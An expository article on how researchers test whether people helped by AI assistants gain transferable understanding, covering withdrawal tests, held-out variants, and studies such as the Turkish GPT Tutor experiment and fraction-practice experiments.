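# Measuring whether an assisted user gained transferable understanding

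## How understanding differs from following a recipe

People who use AI assistants, meaning chatbots and coding tools that run on large language models, often finish tasks they could not have finished alone. Some finish because the assistant's explanation made the method clear, while others just follow its steps and get stuck as soon as the task changes. Both may produce identical work, so researchers need a further test to tell them apart. Psychologists, education researchers and computer scientists have tried several.

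Assisted performance is how well a person does a task while the assistant is available. Recipe-following means completing a task by carrying out given steps without knowing why they work or when they fail. Transferable understanding means knowing why a method works well enough to adapt it to cases they haven't been shown.

### The multiplication table

Suppose a user wants a multiplication table in a spreadsheet. The numbers 1 to 10 run down column A, starting in cell A2, and again along row 1, starting in B1. In B2 the user types =A2*B1, gets 1, and copies the formula across the row. The row should start 1, 2, 3, 4, but it starts 1, 2, 6, 24.

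By default, a spreadsheet treats a cell reference as a position relative to the formula. Microsoft's *Switch between relative, absolute, and mixed references* gives the example of a formula in C2 that refers to A2. The reference is to the cell two columns to the left in the same row, so it changes when someone copies the formula elsewhere. The user's formula in B2 multiplies the cell on its left by the cell above. When copied to D2, it still does that, but the cell on its left is now C2, which holds a product instead of one of the numbers in column A.

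The user asks an assistant how to stop the formula from shifting, and the assistant suggests adding dollar signs. A dollar sign before the letter fixes the column, and one before the number fixes the row. Microsoft explains that with both in place, the formula stays the same when copied. The user now has a recipe, which is to lock both the letter and the number of any reference that shifts. Applying it gives =$A$2*$B$1, so every cell in the table shows 1.

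That recipe works in a price list with prices down column A and one tax rate in E1. Each row uses its own price and the same rate, so the formula is =A2*$E$1. The multiplication table requires half-locked references because each cell multiplies the column A factor in its own row by the row 1 factor in its own column. The formula is =$A2*B$1, which becomes =$A5*D$1, or 4 times 3, when copied to D5.

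Someone who knows what each dollar sign does can work this out. But if the job had been the price list, the recipe alone would have produced a column of correct figures, and nobody could have told from the column whether the person who made it understood the recipe. The table wouldn't have shown understanding either if the assistant had typed out the formula =$A2*B$1.

The main tests each ask this user for something beyond the finished sheet:

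- A withdrawal test (a test taken after assistance, with the assistant and anything equivalent unavailable) asks the user to build the table again alone.
- A held-out variant, which needs the same idea but which the user never saw during assistance, could be a new sheet with loan amounts down the side and interest rates across the top.
- A request for an explanation asks why the dollar signs stand before the A and before the 1 and nowhere else.
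- An error-detection test presents several sheets, one of which contains =$A$2*B$1, so that every row repeats the first, and asks the user to find the fault and say what caused it.
- A delayed test asks for the same things next week, after what researchers call a retention interval.

### Right answers from wrong rules

Skemp (1976), in *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding*, distinguished two kinds of understanding in mathematics. Relational understanding is knowing both what to do and why, while instrumental understanding is what he had earlier called "rules without reasons". He describes a boy who had learned to find the third angle of a triangle by adding the other two and subtracting from 180 degrees. The boy got ten questions right, but when the exercise moved on to exterior angles, he kept using the same method and got the next five wrong. Skemp attributed the mistakes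 to the boy extending what he knew, not to stupidity. The boy had no way to tell when the method stopped working.

*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a fuller case. Benny was twelve and worked largely alone through an individualised mathematics programme, in which a pupil passed each skill by scoring at least 80 percent. He had completed more units than most of his class, and his teacher considered him one of her best pupils. Erlwanger interviewed him and found that he converted fractions to decimals by adding the numerator and denominator and inserting a decimal point, so that 2/10 became 1.2. This method gave 1.5 for both 4/11 and 11/4, and Benny saw no problem with that.

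Benny's rule for placing the decimal point is the closest parallel in this literature to the dollar signs. He counted the digits after the decimal points in the question and put the same number after the point in the answer. This works for multiplication, and he correctly gave .2 × .3 × .4 as .024, but he also used it for addition and gave .3 + .4 as .07. When he scored below 80 percent, he looked for the pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit.

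Benny is one boy, so his case does not show how common such pupils are, but it does show that a pupil can pass a long run of tests while holding badly wrong ideas. He also had no assistant doing the work for him. Removing help is therefore not enough to test understanding, because a pupil can still pass by following a recipe if the unaided test looks like the practice.

### Performance during practice and learning that lasts

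Psychologists draw a related distinction between performance and learning. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as the fluctuating behaviour that an observer can measure during or immediately after practice. It defines learning as the relatively permanent change in knowledge or behaviour that supports later recall and use in new situations. The paper reviews experiments in which performance and learning did not change together, including some in which the same change to practice improved one and worsened the other.

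In one experiment, children threw beanbags at a target on the floor. Some practised only from 3 feet, and others only from 2 and 4 feet. On a later test from 3 feet, the children who had practised from 2 and 4 feet were more accurate.

*The Shuffling of Mathematics Practice Problems Boosts Learning* (Rohrer and Taylor, 2007) compared two ways of practising how to find the volumes of four kinds of solid. One group practised in blocks, finishing all the problems on one solid before starting the next, and the other group did the problems in mixed order. The blocked group solved more problems during practice, but a week later the mixed group did far better. This is probably partly because mixed practice makes students choose a method for each problem, whereas students halfway through a block already know which formula to use. An assistant that supplies the right formula also removes that choice,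 but the experiment did not involve an assistant and cannot show that the harm to learning would be the same.

Asking people whether they have learned something is a poor way to find out. Soderstrom and Bjork review studies showing that people tend to take smooth performance during practice as a sign that they are learning, and that some end up preferring the less effective way to practise.

### Near and far transfer

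Transfer means applying what one has learned to a different problem, and transfer distance is how much that problem differs from the practised one. Making a multiplication table with other numbers in its margins is near transfer. It would be far transfer if our user, writing a computer program months later, recognised the same issue of which index should move and which should stay fixed.

Testers can learn more about understanding from a task that differs somewhat from the one practised, as Charles Judd found in an experiment he published in 1908. Boys threw darts at an underwater target, which refraction made appear to be somewhere else. Judd explained refraction to half of them beforehand. The explanation made no significant difference at first, but when he changed the depth of the water, the boys who knew the principle adapted better.

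Psychologists have argued for over a century about how often people manage far transfer. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed the lack of progress on researchers comparing different things under one name, and proposed nine dimensions for describing a test. Three concern what is transferred: the kind of skill, the kind of change in performance that the test measures, and how much the person has to remember unprompted. The other six concern the setting: the field of knowledge, the physical place, the time elapsed, the purpose of the task, the social situation, and the mode (such as writing or speech). On this view, a single effect size for far transfer is misguided. If a user gets the loan sheet ten minutes after the multiplication table, in the same program and the same room, the subject is new but almost everything else is similar. A user who passes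 under those conditions has shown less transfer than one who solves the loan problem at work in the spring.

### Why AI assistants raise the question

Yan and Gašević (2026), in *Agentivism*, argue that generative AI has broken an inference teachers used to make. A correct answer or a fluent essay was once reasonable evidence that its author had learned something, but a learner can now delegate the explaining, drafting and problem solving. The paper is theoretical and relies on other people's experiments, including work in which students wrote better essays with AI but gained no corresponding advantage in subject knowledge. Benny's case suggests the inference was never very safe. Yan and Gašević grant that the gap between performance and learning always existed, but say that AI widens it and makes it common.

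A further reason is how developers train assistants. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Suppose the score is 1 if the user completes the task and 0 if not. An assistant that hands over =$A2*B$1 scores 1 almost every time. An assistant that explains what each dollar sign fixes, and leaves the user to find the formula, scores 1 only when the user finds it. If 80 users in 100 do, explaining scores 0.8 on average. So training on completion gives no credit for understanding and mildly discourages explaining. The users who followed the recipe fail later on another sheet, but the score doesn't include those failures.

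This argument is about incentives and doesn't measure any particular assistant. Developers can score other things, including users' ratings, but ratings have the problem that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, because a user who found the task easy may well feel they learned a lot. Developers could also reward the assistant for the user's result on a later test, but that has its own difficulties.

Following a recipe without understanding it is not a fault. A calculator is useful to people who learn no arithmetic from it, and someone who needs one multiplication table a year should probably just use the formula. Skemp clearly preferred relational understanding, but he also argued the case for rules. He noted that they are often easier to grasp than reasons, bring success sooner, and can be so much quicker and more reliable that mathematicians who know the reasons often use the rule anyway. He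 also accepted that a teacher might sensibly teach only the technique, for instance when pupils need it in science before they can follow why it works. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, similarly says that AI fact-checking tools are valuable partly because they remove unnecessary work.

Testing understanding is most justified when the person will later have to work without the assistant or judge whether its output is right. A table full of ones is obviously wrong, but a wrongly locked cell in a long budget is easier to miss, and someone who knows only the recipe has little basis for checking it.

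### Comparing groups of people

Most of the evidence on these tests comes from comparing average scores, and the studies often express the difference as an effect size. The usual one, Cohen's d, is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation of scores, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their mean:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

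In a classroom experiment published by Rohrer, Dedrick and Burgess in 2014, 140 grade 7 students practised mathematics problems in blocked or mixed order over nine weeks and sat an unannounced test two weeks later. *Interleaving* (The Learning Scientists, 2021) reports that they scored 72% on the problems they had practised in mixed order and 38% on those they had practised in blocks. The study's abstract, reproduced in a Queen's University teaching module (2018), gives an effect size (d) of 1.05, which implies a standard deviation of about 32 points. If scores follow a bell curve, an average score on the mixed material is higher than about 85% of the scores on the blocked material. That figure would be 58% at d = 0.2 and 50% at d = 0.

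Because d depends on the spread of scores, the same gap of 34 points would give a d of 2 in a class with a standard deviation of 17. Two studies with the same d may therefore have found quite different gains in marks.

A difference between groups also means little if the groups differed to begin with. People who choose to use an assistant may be weaker at the task than those who don't, or in more of a hurry. Comparing the same people before and after they start using an assistant doesn't rule out the effects of other changes over the same period. In a colonoscopy study that Trattner discusses, the detection rate for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) when doctors worked without AI was 28.4% before their clinics introduced an AI aid and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have lost some skill, but the study's design cannot separate that from anything else that may have changed over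 those months.

Random assignment deals with self-selection by giving people the assistant at random. The groups then differ in prior ability, motivation and everything else only by chance, and these differences tend to shrink as the groups grow. Researchers normally compare everyone by assigned group, including people who didn't use the assistant as intended, because dropping them would reintroduce self-selection. The comparison can still be biased if many people from one group skip the final test. It also measures only the assistant's overall effect, so a study that randomises access to a chatbot can show that access lowered later scores without showing whether the cause was less effort, less practice or misplaced trust.

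The result also depends on what the comparison group did. People who used an assistant may later do worse than people who practised alone and still have learned something. Trattner asks researchers to always state what the assisted group is being compared with, and to distinguish the transfer effect (the effect of past assistance on later unaided work) from the availability effect (the effect of having the assistant available now).

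## Taking the assistant away in mathematics lessons

The most direct way to find out whether users learned anything from an assistant's help is a withdrawal test, which measures how they perform without it. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports one with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey.

### Three ways to practise

The experiment ran in the autumn of 2023 in about fifty classes from grades 9 to 11. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, according to the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a teacher reviewed a topic and solved an example or two on the board. The students practised on problems their teachers had written, then sat an exam with books and laptops closed. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their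 grades.

Only the practice period differed between classes. Some students had their textbook and notes but no laptop. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window running on OpenAI's GPT-4, with instructions that contained the current problem and told the model to act as a tutor. The rest had GPT Tutor, which looked the same but had much fuller instructions. These included the correct solution, common student mistakes and teachers' advice on responding to them, and they told the model to give hints without revealing the answer.

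The school already places students in ordinary classrooms at random, and the researchers assigned whole classrooms to the three conditions. They left out the honours classes, which the school does not fill at random. The scores in the table are on a scale of 0 to 100 and come from applying the researchers' estimated differences to the average scores of the students without AI.

| Practice condition | Practice score | Exam score |
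|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI, while the GPT Tutor students scored about the same as students who had never had AI.

The 17% loss is a fraction of a low score, so it comes to only 5.4 points out of 100, an effect size of about 0.2. Given the standard error, the true loss could be between roughly 1 and 10 points. The harm is modest, though the tool had appeared to help a great deal.

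Each exam problem was conceptually very similar to one of the practice problems, and students took the exam in the same session, so it tested near transfer. A student could have passed by repeating steps learned half an hour earlier, as Benny might have done. This makes the GPT Base result more telling, because those students remembered even the steps less well. The GPT Tutor result is harder to interpret, because students who had followed hints may have understood the methods better or worse than the textbook group, and an exam so similar to the practice might not have shown the difference.

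GPT-4 was also poor at mathematics in 2023. Bastani and colleagues sent GPT Base the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it was right 51% of the time. The students may therefore have done badly because the chatbot had taught them wrong methods.

To check this, the researchers compared problems GPT-4 tended to get right with problems it tended to get wrong. They estimated that during practice, access to GPT Base raised scores by about 36 points on a problem it always solved correctly and lowered them by about 9 on one where its reasoning was always faulty, as one would expect if students were copying. On the matching exam problems, GPT-4's faulty reasoning did not detectably affect how much the GPT Base students lost, although there was weak evidence that its arithmetic errors increased the loss. Bastani and colleagues conclude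 that students did worse mainly because they used the chatbot as a "crutch" and did not work through the material.

Students with GPT Base did worse on the exam, but they did not think they had done worse or learned less. Students with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better, but they had not.

### A quarter of an hour with fractions

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave the assistant the correct answers so that it would not give participants wrong ones. They recruited 1,222 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and ran three experiments of about 15 minutes each.

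In the first experiment, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, starting with ones like 5/6 − 1/3 and ending with three-step calculations. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar. Its instructions included each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the answer. Everyone then did three more problems without GPT-5. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers, so Liu and colleagues use skipping to measure persistence.

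The second experiment repeated this with more people, and the third used reading questions in the style of the SAT, an American college admissions test. These are the results on the three unassisted problems at the end:

| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
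| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first row is probably too large, because Liu and colleagues excluded many of the weakest people in the control group but few in the AI group. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, and people who were bad at fractions could reach 3 by copying from the assistant. After this and an attention check, 185 of the 191 people in the AI group remained, but only 120 of the 163 in the control group.

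In the repeat experiment, the researchers screened people with three easy problems before anyone had seen the assistant, and the two groups then lost similar shares of their participants. The gap shrank to 6 points, and the effect size fell from 0.45 to 0.20. Among people who had solved all three screening problems, the gap was 7 points. The repeat gives the better estimate for fractions, and the loss is about the same size as in the Turkish exam.

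The evidence that AI makes people give up more readily is less consistent. In the repeat experiment, the difference in skipping was not statistically significant (p = 0.24), so the claim depends on the flawed first experiment and the reading experiment. The reading experiment had 168 participants after exclusions and counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

The test is also flawed as a measure of transfer. In both fraction experiments, the first of the three final problems was (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, which participants had already seen during practice. Someone who remembered the answer, 11/20, could get it right without calculating. The other two problems were new but very similar to the practised ones.

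In the repeat, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who said they mainly got answers from it solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and the few who said they had not used it solved 89%. The groups had done about equally well on the screening problems, which makes it less likely that those who mainly got answers were worse at fractions to begin with. But people chose how to use the assistant, and someone who wanted to finish quickly would ask for answers and also put little effort into the last three problems. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison does not establish causation.

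### What a drop after withdrawal means

The effect on learning is best measured by comparing groups that take the same exam under the same conditions. How far each group's scores fall when the assistant is removed can be misleading. In the Turkish experiment, scores fell by about 15 points from practice to exam in the GPT Base classes and by about 33 in the GPT Tutor classes, which would suggest that the tutor did twice the damage. But the GPT Tutor students did as well on the exam as those who had never had AI. Their scores fell further because the tutor had raised their practice scores more.

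That gap could have at least three causes. The first is a lack of practice. A student who asks for the answer does not choose a method or carry it out, and so has less to draw on later. The GPT Tutor results fit this explanation well, since students using it did more of the work themselves and showed no detectable loss. The results for students who asked for answers in the fraction experiment also fit, though the caveat about who those students were still applies.

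Another possibility is that participants become less persistent. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels slower and harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle through a problem don't learn that they can solve it. If so, a participant may still be able to add fractions but not make the effort.

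The table allows a rough check on how much of the gap giving up could explain, because the researchers counted skipped problems as wrong. In the repeated fraction experiment, the AI group's solve rate was 6 points lower and its skip rate 3 points higher. The differences were 13 and 7 points in the reading experiment, and 17 and 9 in the first fraction experiment. Even if the AI group had solved all the extra problems it skipped, about half of each gap would remain. Some of the remainder may be due to carelessness, which is also a kind of giving up but doesn't show up in skip rates.

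Surprise is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. The assistant disappeared without warning, although the instructions had said it would be unavailable for some problems. Anyone might do worse for a few minutes after losing a tool, whatever they had learned. In the later two experiments, Liu and colleagues also gave the control group a sidebar, with worked examples or reading tips, and removed it before the final problems. This controls for the change in the screen's appearance, but losing a page of tips is very different from losing an assistant that answers every question.

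A lack of practice looks like the main reason the Turkish students did worse after using GPT Base. They went through the same routine four times, so the exam can hardly have surprised them by the second session, and it counted towards their grades, which gave them a reason to try. A passing loss of effort is a much more plausible contributor for the Prolific participants, who had three problems left and nothing at stake.

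An experiment could separate these causes better than either study did. Researchers could tell a random half of the participants exactly when they will lose the assistant. Or they could test everyone the next day, when any annoyance at losing it should have faded but participants would still lack any practice they had missed. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and say they don't know whether the effect lasts even for hours.

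### Two effects and two random assignments

The GPT Tutor result shows how easily people could confuse the transfer effect with the availability effect. Trattner gives each a formula. His setting is fact-checking, but nothing in the formulas depends on that. In simplified notation, and under the names used so far, they are:

transfer effect = average of [Y_later(c) − Y_later(k)]

availability effect = average of [Y_now(c, with) − Y_now(c, without)]

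Y is a person's score on a problem, c is one way of practising, such as with an assistant, and k is what people did instead. The first formula compares scores after c with scores after k on a later test of new problems, taken without the assistant. In the second formula, everyone has practised in way c, and the comparison is between solving a problem with the assistant and solving it without. Trattner calls this availability effect "Tool-Removal Cost", but warns that it doesn't measure lost skill or dependence. For example, a pocket calculator has a large availability effect for an accountant who has lost no skill.

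Each formula subtracts one score from another for the same person on the same problem. No one can provide both scores, so researchers need to assign people randomly to two groups and use each group's scores to estimate what the other group would have scored under the other condition.

Bastani and colleagues randomised how students practised, and everyone then sat the exam alone. This identifies a transfer effect, though only over a very short retention interval. It does not measure how much GPT Base would have helped on the exam, because nobody sat the exam with it. To measure that, the researchers would have needed to randomise again at the end of practice, letting half of the GPT Base students keep their laptops for the exam.

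If the same people do some problems with the assistant and then some without, the difference mixes the tool's effect with practice, fatigue and anything else that changes as they go along. Trattner points this out about a study of health claims that always put the assisted items first. The second coin toss also creates a problem, because students who kept their laptops would have had more exposure to AI than the others by the time of any later test. Trattner's remedy is to choose at random who takes this extra test at all, and to estimate the transfer effect from those who don't. Dividing students into these groups requires many participants.

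The choice of comparator can change the conclusion about an assistant even when the measurements are perfect, as a made-up example from Trattner shows. On a later unassisted test, people score 70% if they practised with AI, 70% if they practised alone, and 60% if they did not practise. Right after AI practice, having the assistant raises scores by 20 points, for instance from 70% to 90%.

Compared with practising alone, the transfer effect is 0. The assistant helps people a great deal while they have it, but without it they do only as well as they would have after practising alone. Trattner calls this pattern "verification on loan". Compared with no practice, the transfer effect is +10 points, so the assistant has taught people something. Which comparison matters more depends on what people would otherwise have done with the time. A student whose teacher has set 20 problems would have done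 them alone, but somebody who only attempts a task because an assistant makes it manageable might have done nothing.

Neither the Turkish experiment nor the three by Liu and colleagues had a group that did no practice. The comparison groups practiced either with a textbook or alone, and those who practiced alone saw the correct solution after a wrong answer. GPT Base students may therefore have ended the session knowing more than when they started.

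Trattner also argues that failing to find a difference does not show that two groups are equal, because a small or noisy study will often miss a real difference. Researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference they would ignore, and claim equality only if the whole margin of error (he suggests a 90% confidence interval) falls within that range. Calculated from the published standard error, the interval for GPT Tutor runs from roughly 2.5 points below the textbook group to 2 points above. Researchers willing to ignore a difference of 3 points out of 100 could therefore call the groups equal, but not if a 1-point difference mattered to them.

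### When people did better after help

People who receive help do not always end up behind their comparison group. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked people on Prolific to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for a series of fictional characters. Participants made five choices alone, then 14 with one of several kinds of AI help or none, then five more alone. The analysis covers 628 of the participants.

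One of the characters, Natalie, is 62 and retired, does little exercise, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates: its intensity suits her, it builds strength and flexibility, and she can do it indoors in a group, which she prefers. A contrastive explanation starts with the mistake a person is likely to make. Here, the AI explains that many people would choose resistance training for Natalie, which may build muscle better but does less for her flexibility. Buçinca and colleagues identified the likely mistake using a simple model trained on choices that laypeople had made without help.

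On the last five characters, after adjustment for the first five, people who had seen contrastive explanations chose correctly 47% of the time, compared with 32% for people who had never had AI (effect size 0.65). People who had seen ordinary explanations scored 39%, which was significantly worse than the contrastive group but not significantly better than the group without AI. During the assisted part, accuracy was almost the same with both kinds of explanation (56% and 58%), so nobody could have told from assisted performance which kind was teaching people more.

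The sign differs here partly because of the comparison group. The people without AI made the same 14 choices but saw no explanations, so they had little to learn from, and they scored about the same at the end as in the middle. It is much harder for an AI group to outscore people who practise fractions and see the right solution after each mistake. The comparison also slightly favours the AI groups, because the researchers removed people who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise from those groups only. Comparing the two kinds of explanation avoids both problems, since everyone in that comparison had AI and faced the same exclusions. The 8-point difference between them is the best evidence in the study that the content of help affects what people retain, though it comes from one task and five choices per person, made immediately afterwards.

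The explanation about Natalie also teaches something that applies to other characters, that a person with two goals may need an exercise that serves both. GPT Base mostly gave answers to particular problems. This difference may be why help from the explanation carried over and help from GPT Base did not, although the tasks differ too much for the comparison to prove it.

### If the assistant is always there

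A common objection to all these tests is that they measure something nobody needs. People carry assistants on their phones, so an exam without one may be about as informative as testing a taxi driver without a map. If the assistant will always be available, its availability effect is a permanent gain and a negative transfer effect does no harm.

This is right for some tasks, such as when someone needs one multiplication table a year. Besides the prospect of working without help later, Trattner lists three conditions that make transfer matter most: people use the tool repeatedly, the task involves strategies they could learn, and mistakes have real consequences. Many everyday uses don't meet all of these conditions. He also says researchers should test the effect of withholding a tool in simulations, not in real high-stakes decisions.

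Bastani and colleagues answer the objection by pointing out that assistants make mistakes, and that people who have not learned a skill may be unable to spot them. Their example is autopilot, which the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to use less so that they could still fly when it failed. Wrong advice lowered accuracy in the exercise study, where the AI was designed to be right on 10 of the 14 assisted choices. On the other four, people with AI were correct 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people working alone.

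This reply has two weaknesses. First, GPT-4's 51% is three years old, and assistants have since become far better at school mathematics, so the case for checking them is now stronger in other subjects. Second, someone who can do a task may still miss another's mistakes in it. In the exercise study, people given contrastive explanations learned more than people given ordinary ones, but both groups followed the AI's bad suggestions 58% of the time. The bad suggestions were hard to spot, since the researchers had picked the errors that laypeople were most likely to make themselves. A withdrawal test therefore gives only indirect evidence about whether someone can supervise an assistant.

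Liu and colleagues have a different answer, which applies mainly to children. A skill can be worth having because later learning depends on it, even if people rarely use it directly. A calculator can do fractions, but pupils who never master them will struggle with algebra, where problems don't come as fractions to type in. The argument seems right for fractions and reading.

Taken literally, the objection that people will always have the assistant calls for an experiment in which everyone uses it on the final test, to see whether those who learned the skill first do better. A student who understands fractions may ask better questions and notice absurd answers, or may do no better than one who types in the problem and copies the result. None of these experiments can settle which, because each took the assistant away from everyone at the end.

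Researchers can also make withdrawal less artificial by removing fewer resources. Trattner asks them to state exactly what people may still use, since a test with web search and notes measures a different ability from a test with neither. Students in the Turkish exam had no books or AI, which suits a school that sets closed-book exams. A fairer test for an office worker would remove only the assistant and leave the search engine and old spreadsheets.

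## Testing people on problems they have not seen

Testing people without the assistant doesn't show whether their understanding transfers if the test problems are too similar to the practice problems, as they were in the Turkish exam and the fraction experiments. Held-out variants avoid this problem, but they are harder to write than they look. A badly chosen set can make people appear to have learned or forgotten something when they haven't.

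### Two ways to change a problem

A problem has a surface, which is its story, numbers and layout, and a structure, which is the set of relations that determines which method works. A tester can change the surface and keep the structure. For example, a spreadsheet of loan amounts and interest rates needs the same half-locked references, such as $A2 and B$1, as a multiplication table. This test identifies users who have learned the dollar signs only as a step in making multiplication tables.

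The tester can also keep the surface of a problem and change its structure. Suppose the new sheet has the same numbers 1 to 10 down the side and along the top, but each cell must multiply the number at the left of its row by the last number in the top row, in K1. The right formula is =$A2*$K$1, and a user who types =$A2*B$1 because the sheet looks familiar gets the wrong table. Benny failed on a problem of this kind when he used his multiplication rule to add .3 and .4. A National Academies chapter on learning and transfer calls transfer negative when experience with one kind of task makes people worse at a related one.

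*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) gives a set of items that vary the evidence and the topic while testing the same rule, that a finding may not hold for people unlike those studied. People first judge whether a sports drink improves the performance of adults who don't exercise regularly. If the only trial was in trained athletes, they should withhold judgment. If a trial in adults who don't exercise found a benefit, they should accept the claim, and if it found that the drink worsened performance, they should reject it. People then apply the rule to a new topic by judging whether a reading app helps adults who are learning a second language, when the only trial was in children. They should again withhold judgment.

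Trattner also wants the test to include some items that only just pass the rule. A trial in office workers who rarely exercise does bear on the claim about the sports drink, but someone who has only learned to be suspicious would probably dismiss it. If every trial in the test were unsuitable, that person would get full marks. Trattner also averages a person's accuracy over the three kinds of claim, so anyone who gives the same response every time scores only a third.

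### Making the new problems comparable

New problems may be easier or harder than the practised ones. In a fact-checking study, for example, if the practice claims were easy and the test claims hard, the drop in accuracy would look like forgetting. Trattner therefore recommends, in his protocol for evaluating fact-checking tools, rotating matched lists of items between people. With two lists, half the participants practise on list A and take the test on list B, and the other half do the reverse. Each list then appears equally often in each phase, so a difference in difficulty between the lists cancels out on average.

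Researchers who skip the rotation can still compare two groups on the same test, since a hard item is hard for both, but they can't conclude from a difference between practice and test scores that people improved or got worse. They should also try the items out first, because an item that everyone gets right or everyone gets wrong can't show a difference between the groups.

A supposedly new item may also be a practised one in different words. Trattner suggests using software to look for shared wording and similar meaning, then having people read the items. Human readers matter because two problems can share almost no words and still have the same answer for the same reason.

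His protocol sorts new claims by transfer distance. Near claims resemble the practised ones in subject and type of evidence. Intermediate claims share the subject but rest on another type of evidence. Far claims come from a different subject but must be checked in the same way. After practice on drug trials, a near claim might concern another drug trial, an intermediate claim might rest on a survey of patients, and a far claim might be a politician's statement about crime.

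Each distance needs several different items. If the only far claim is confusing, people will fail it for reasons unrelated to distance, and testing 500 people instead of 50 will only measure performance on that claim more precisely. Trattner also warns against confounding distance with truth. If all the far claims were false, people who doubt everything would appear to transfer their learning very well.

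Even with several items, far problems may be harder for everyone, so a lower score on them does not by itself show poor transfer. Suppose people who practised with AI score 80% on near problems and 60% on far ones, while people who practised alone score 75% and 55%. Both groups drop by 20 points and the AI group stays 5 points ahead, so the drop reflects the difficulty of the problems rather than how people practised.

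### The general and the tumour

People often fail a far variant even when they know everything they need to solve it. The classic demonstration is *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980), which used a puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue on the way to it, while weak rays would harm neither. How can the doctor destroy the tumour and spare the tissue?

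Before trying the tumour problem, participants read about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. The roads to it were mined, and the mines would go off under a large force but not a small one. The general therefore split his army into small groups, which took different roads and reached the fortress at the same time. The doctor can similarly aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet.

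Pedone et al. (2001) summarise these and later experiments. About 10% of people found this solution without reading a story, and about 30% did after reading the one about the general. When the experimenters hinted that the story might help, about another 50% found it. So roughly half the participants could use the story but didn't think to do so without a hint. Novick and Holyoak (1991) explain that if people do better with a hint than without one, part of their difficulty is retrieving what they already know. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the 1980 experiment and also found that the hint helped significantly.

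Participants often failed to use the story even when they remembered it, so forgetting was not the main obstacle. In one of the original experiments, they memorised it along with two unrelated stories. They could retrieve and apply it when told to, but far fewer did so without the hint. The same thing happened when Gick and Holyoak presented the story between two attempts at the tumour problem, when it should have been fresh.

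A person who fails a far variant may have understood the method but not noticed that it applied. To check for this, a tester can pose the problem without comment and, if the person fails, point out that the earlier work is relevant. Some people would succeed on a second attempt without the hint, so it is better to give it to a random half of those who fail, let them all try again, and compare the results. The score without a hint better predicts what someone will do at work, where nobody will give them one, while the score after a hint is better evidence of what they learned from the assistant's explanation. But a hint also helps people who have only memorized the steps choose which ones to use, so success after a hint shows understanding only if the problem requires adapting those steps.

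The problems in these experiments came from very different fields. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that beginners in statistics, programming and word processing often use one example as a guide to another, but that unprompted transfer is much rarer when the two problems come from different fields and look different. A spreadsheet user will probably spot the link between a multiplication table and a loan table more often than Gick and Holyoak's participants linked the fortress problem to the tumour problem.

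Whether two problems share a structure is also a matter of judgment. Gick and Holyoak point out that the military story mentions many roads, whereas the tumour problem doesn't mention that rays can come from several sides. Mines would also destroy an army that attacked in full force, whereas full-strength rays would destroy the tissue around them. When Gick and Holyoak changed the military problem so that it matched the medical one less well, fewer people transferred the solution, although it would still have worked on the tumour. If many people fail a variant, the tester should check that its structure matches the original problem's as closely as intended.

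### Sixteen new health claims

Trattner illustrates his protocol with a study that tested people on new claims after a delay. The researchers randomly assigned 552 US adults to one of three ways of practising on ten health claims. One group saw the AI's verdict before judging each claim (answer-first). Another saw the evidence and had to judge the claim before seeing the AI's verdict (evidence-first). The third practised with sources. After a median of eight days, 474 people returned and judged sixteen new claims, with cards summarising the evidence but no AI.

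Members of the evidence-first group had to think before they saw an answer, but their odds of a correct judgment were 0.791 times those of the answer-first group (95% confidence interval 0.624 to 1.002). The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups. If the answer-first group were right 70% of the time, the evidence-first group would be right about 65% of the time, with an interval from about 59% to 70%.

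The interval therefore includes both a loss of around 11 points and no difference. Trattner also checked whether the two groups were equal to within 5 points, and that was inconclusive too. The study makes it unlikely that evidence-first practice was much better, since nearly the whole interval is on the side of a loss, but this applies only to the people who came back.

The odds ratio compares two ways of using AI, so it cannot show whether either was better or worse than practising without it. Every group practised, and the researchers used a fixed set of claims for each phase instead of rotating the sets between phases, so the results cannot show whether participants became better or worse at judging claims. The AI's verdicts were also always correct, so the study did not test what people learn from an assistant that makes mistakes.

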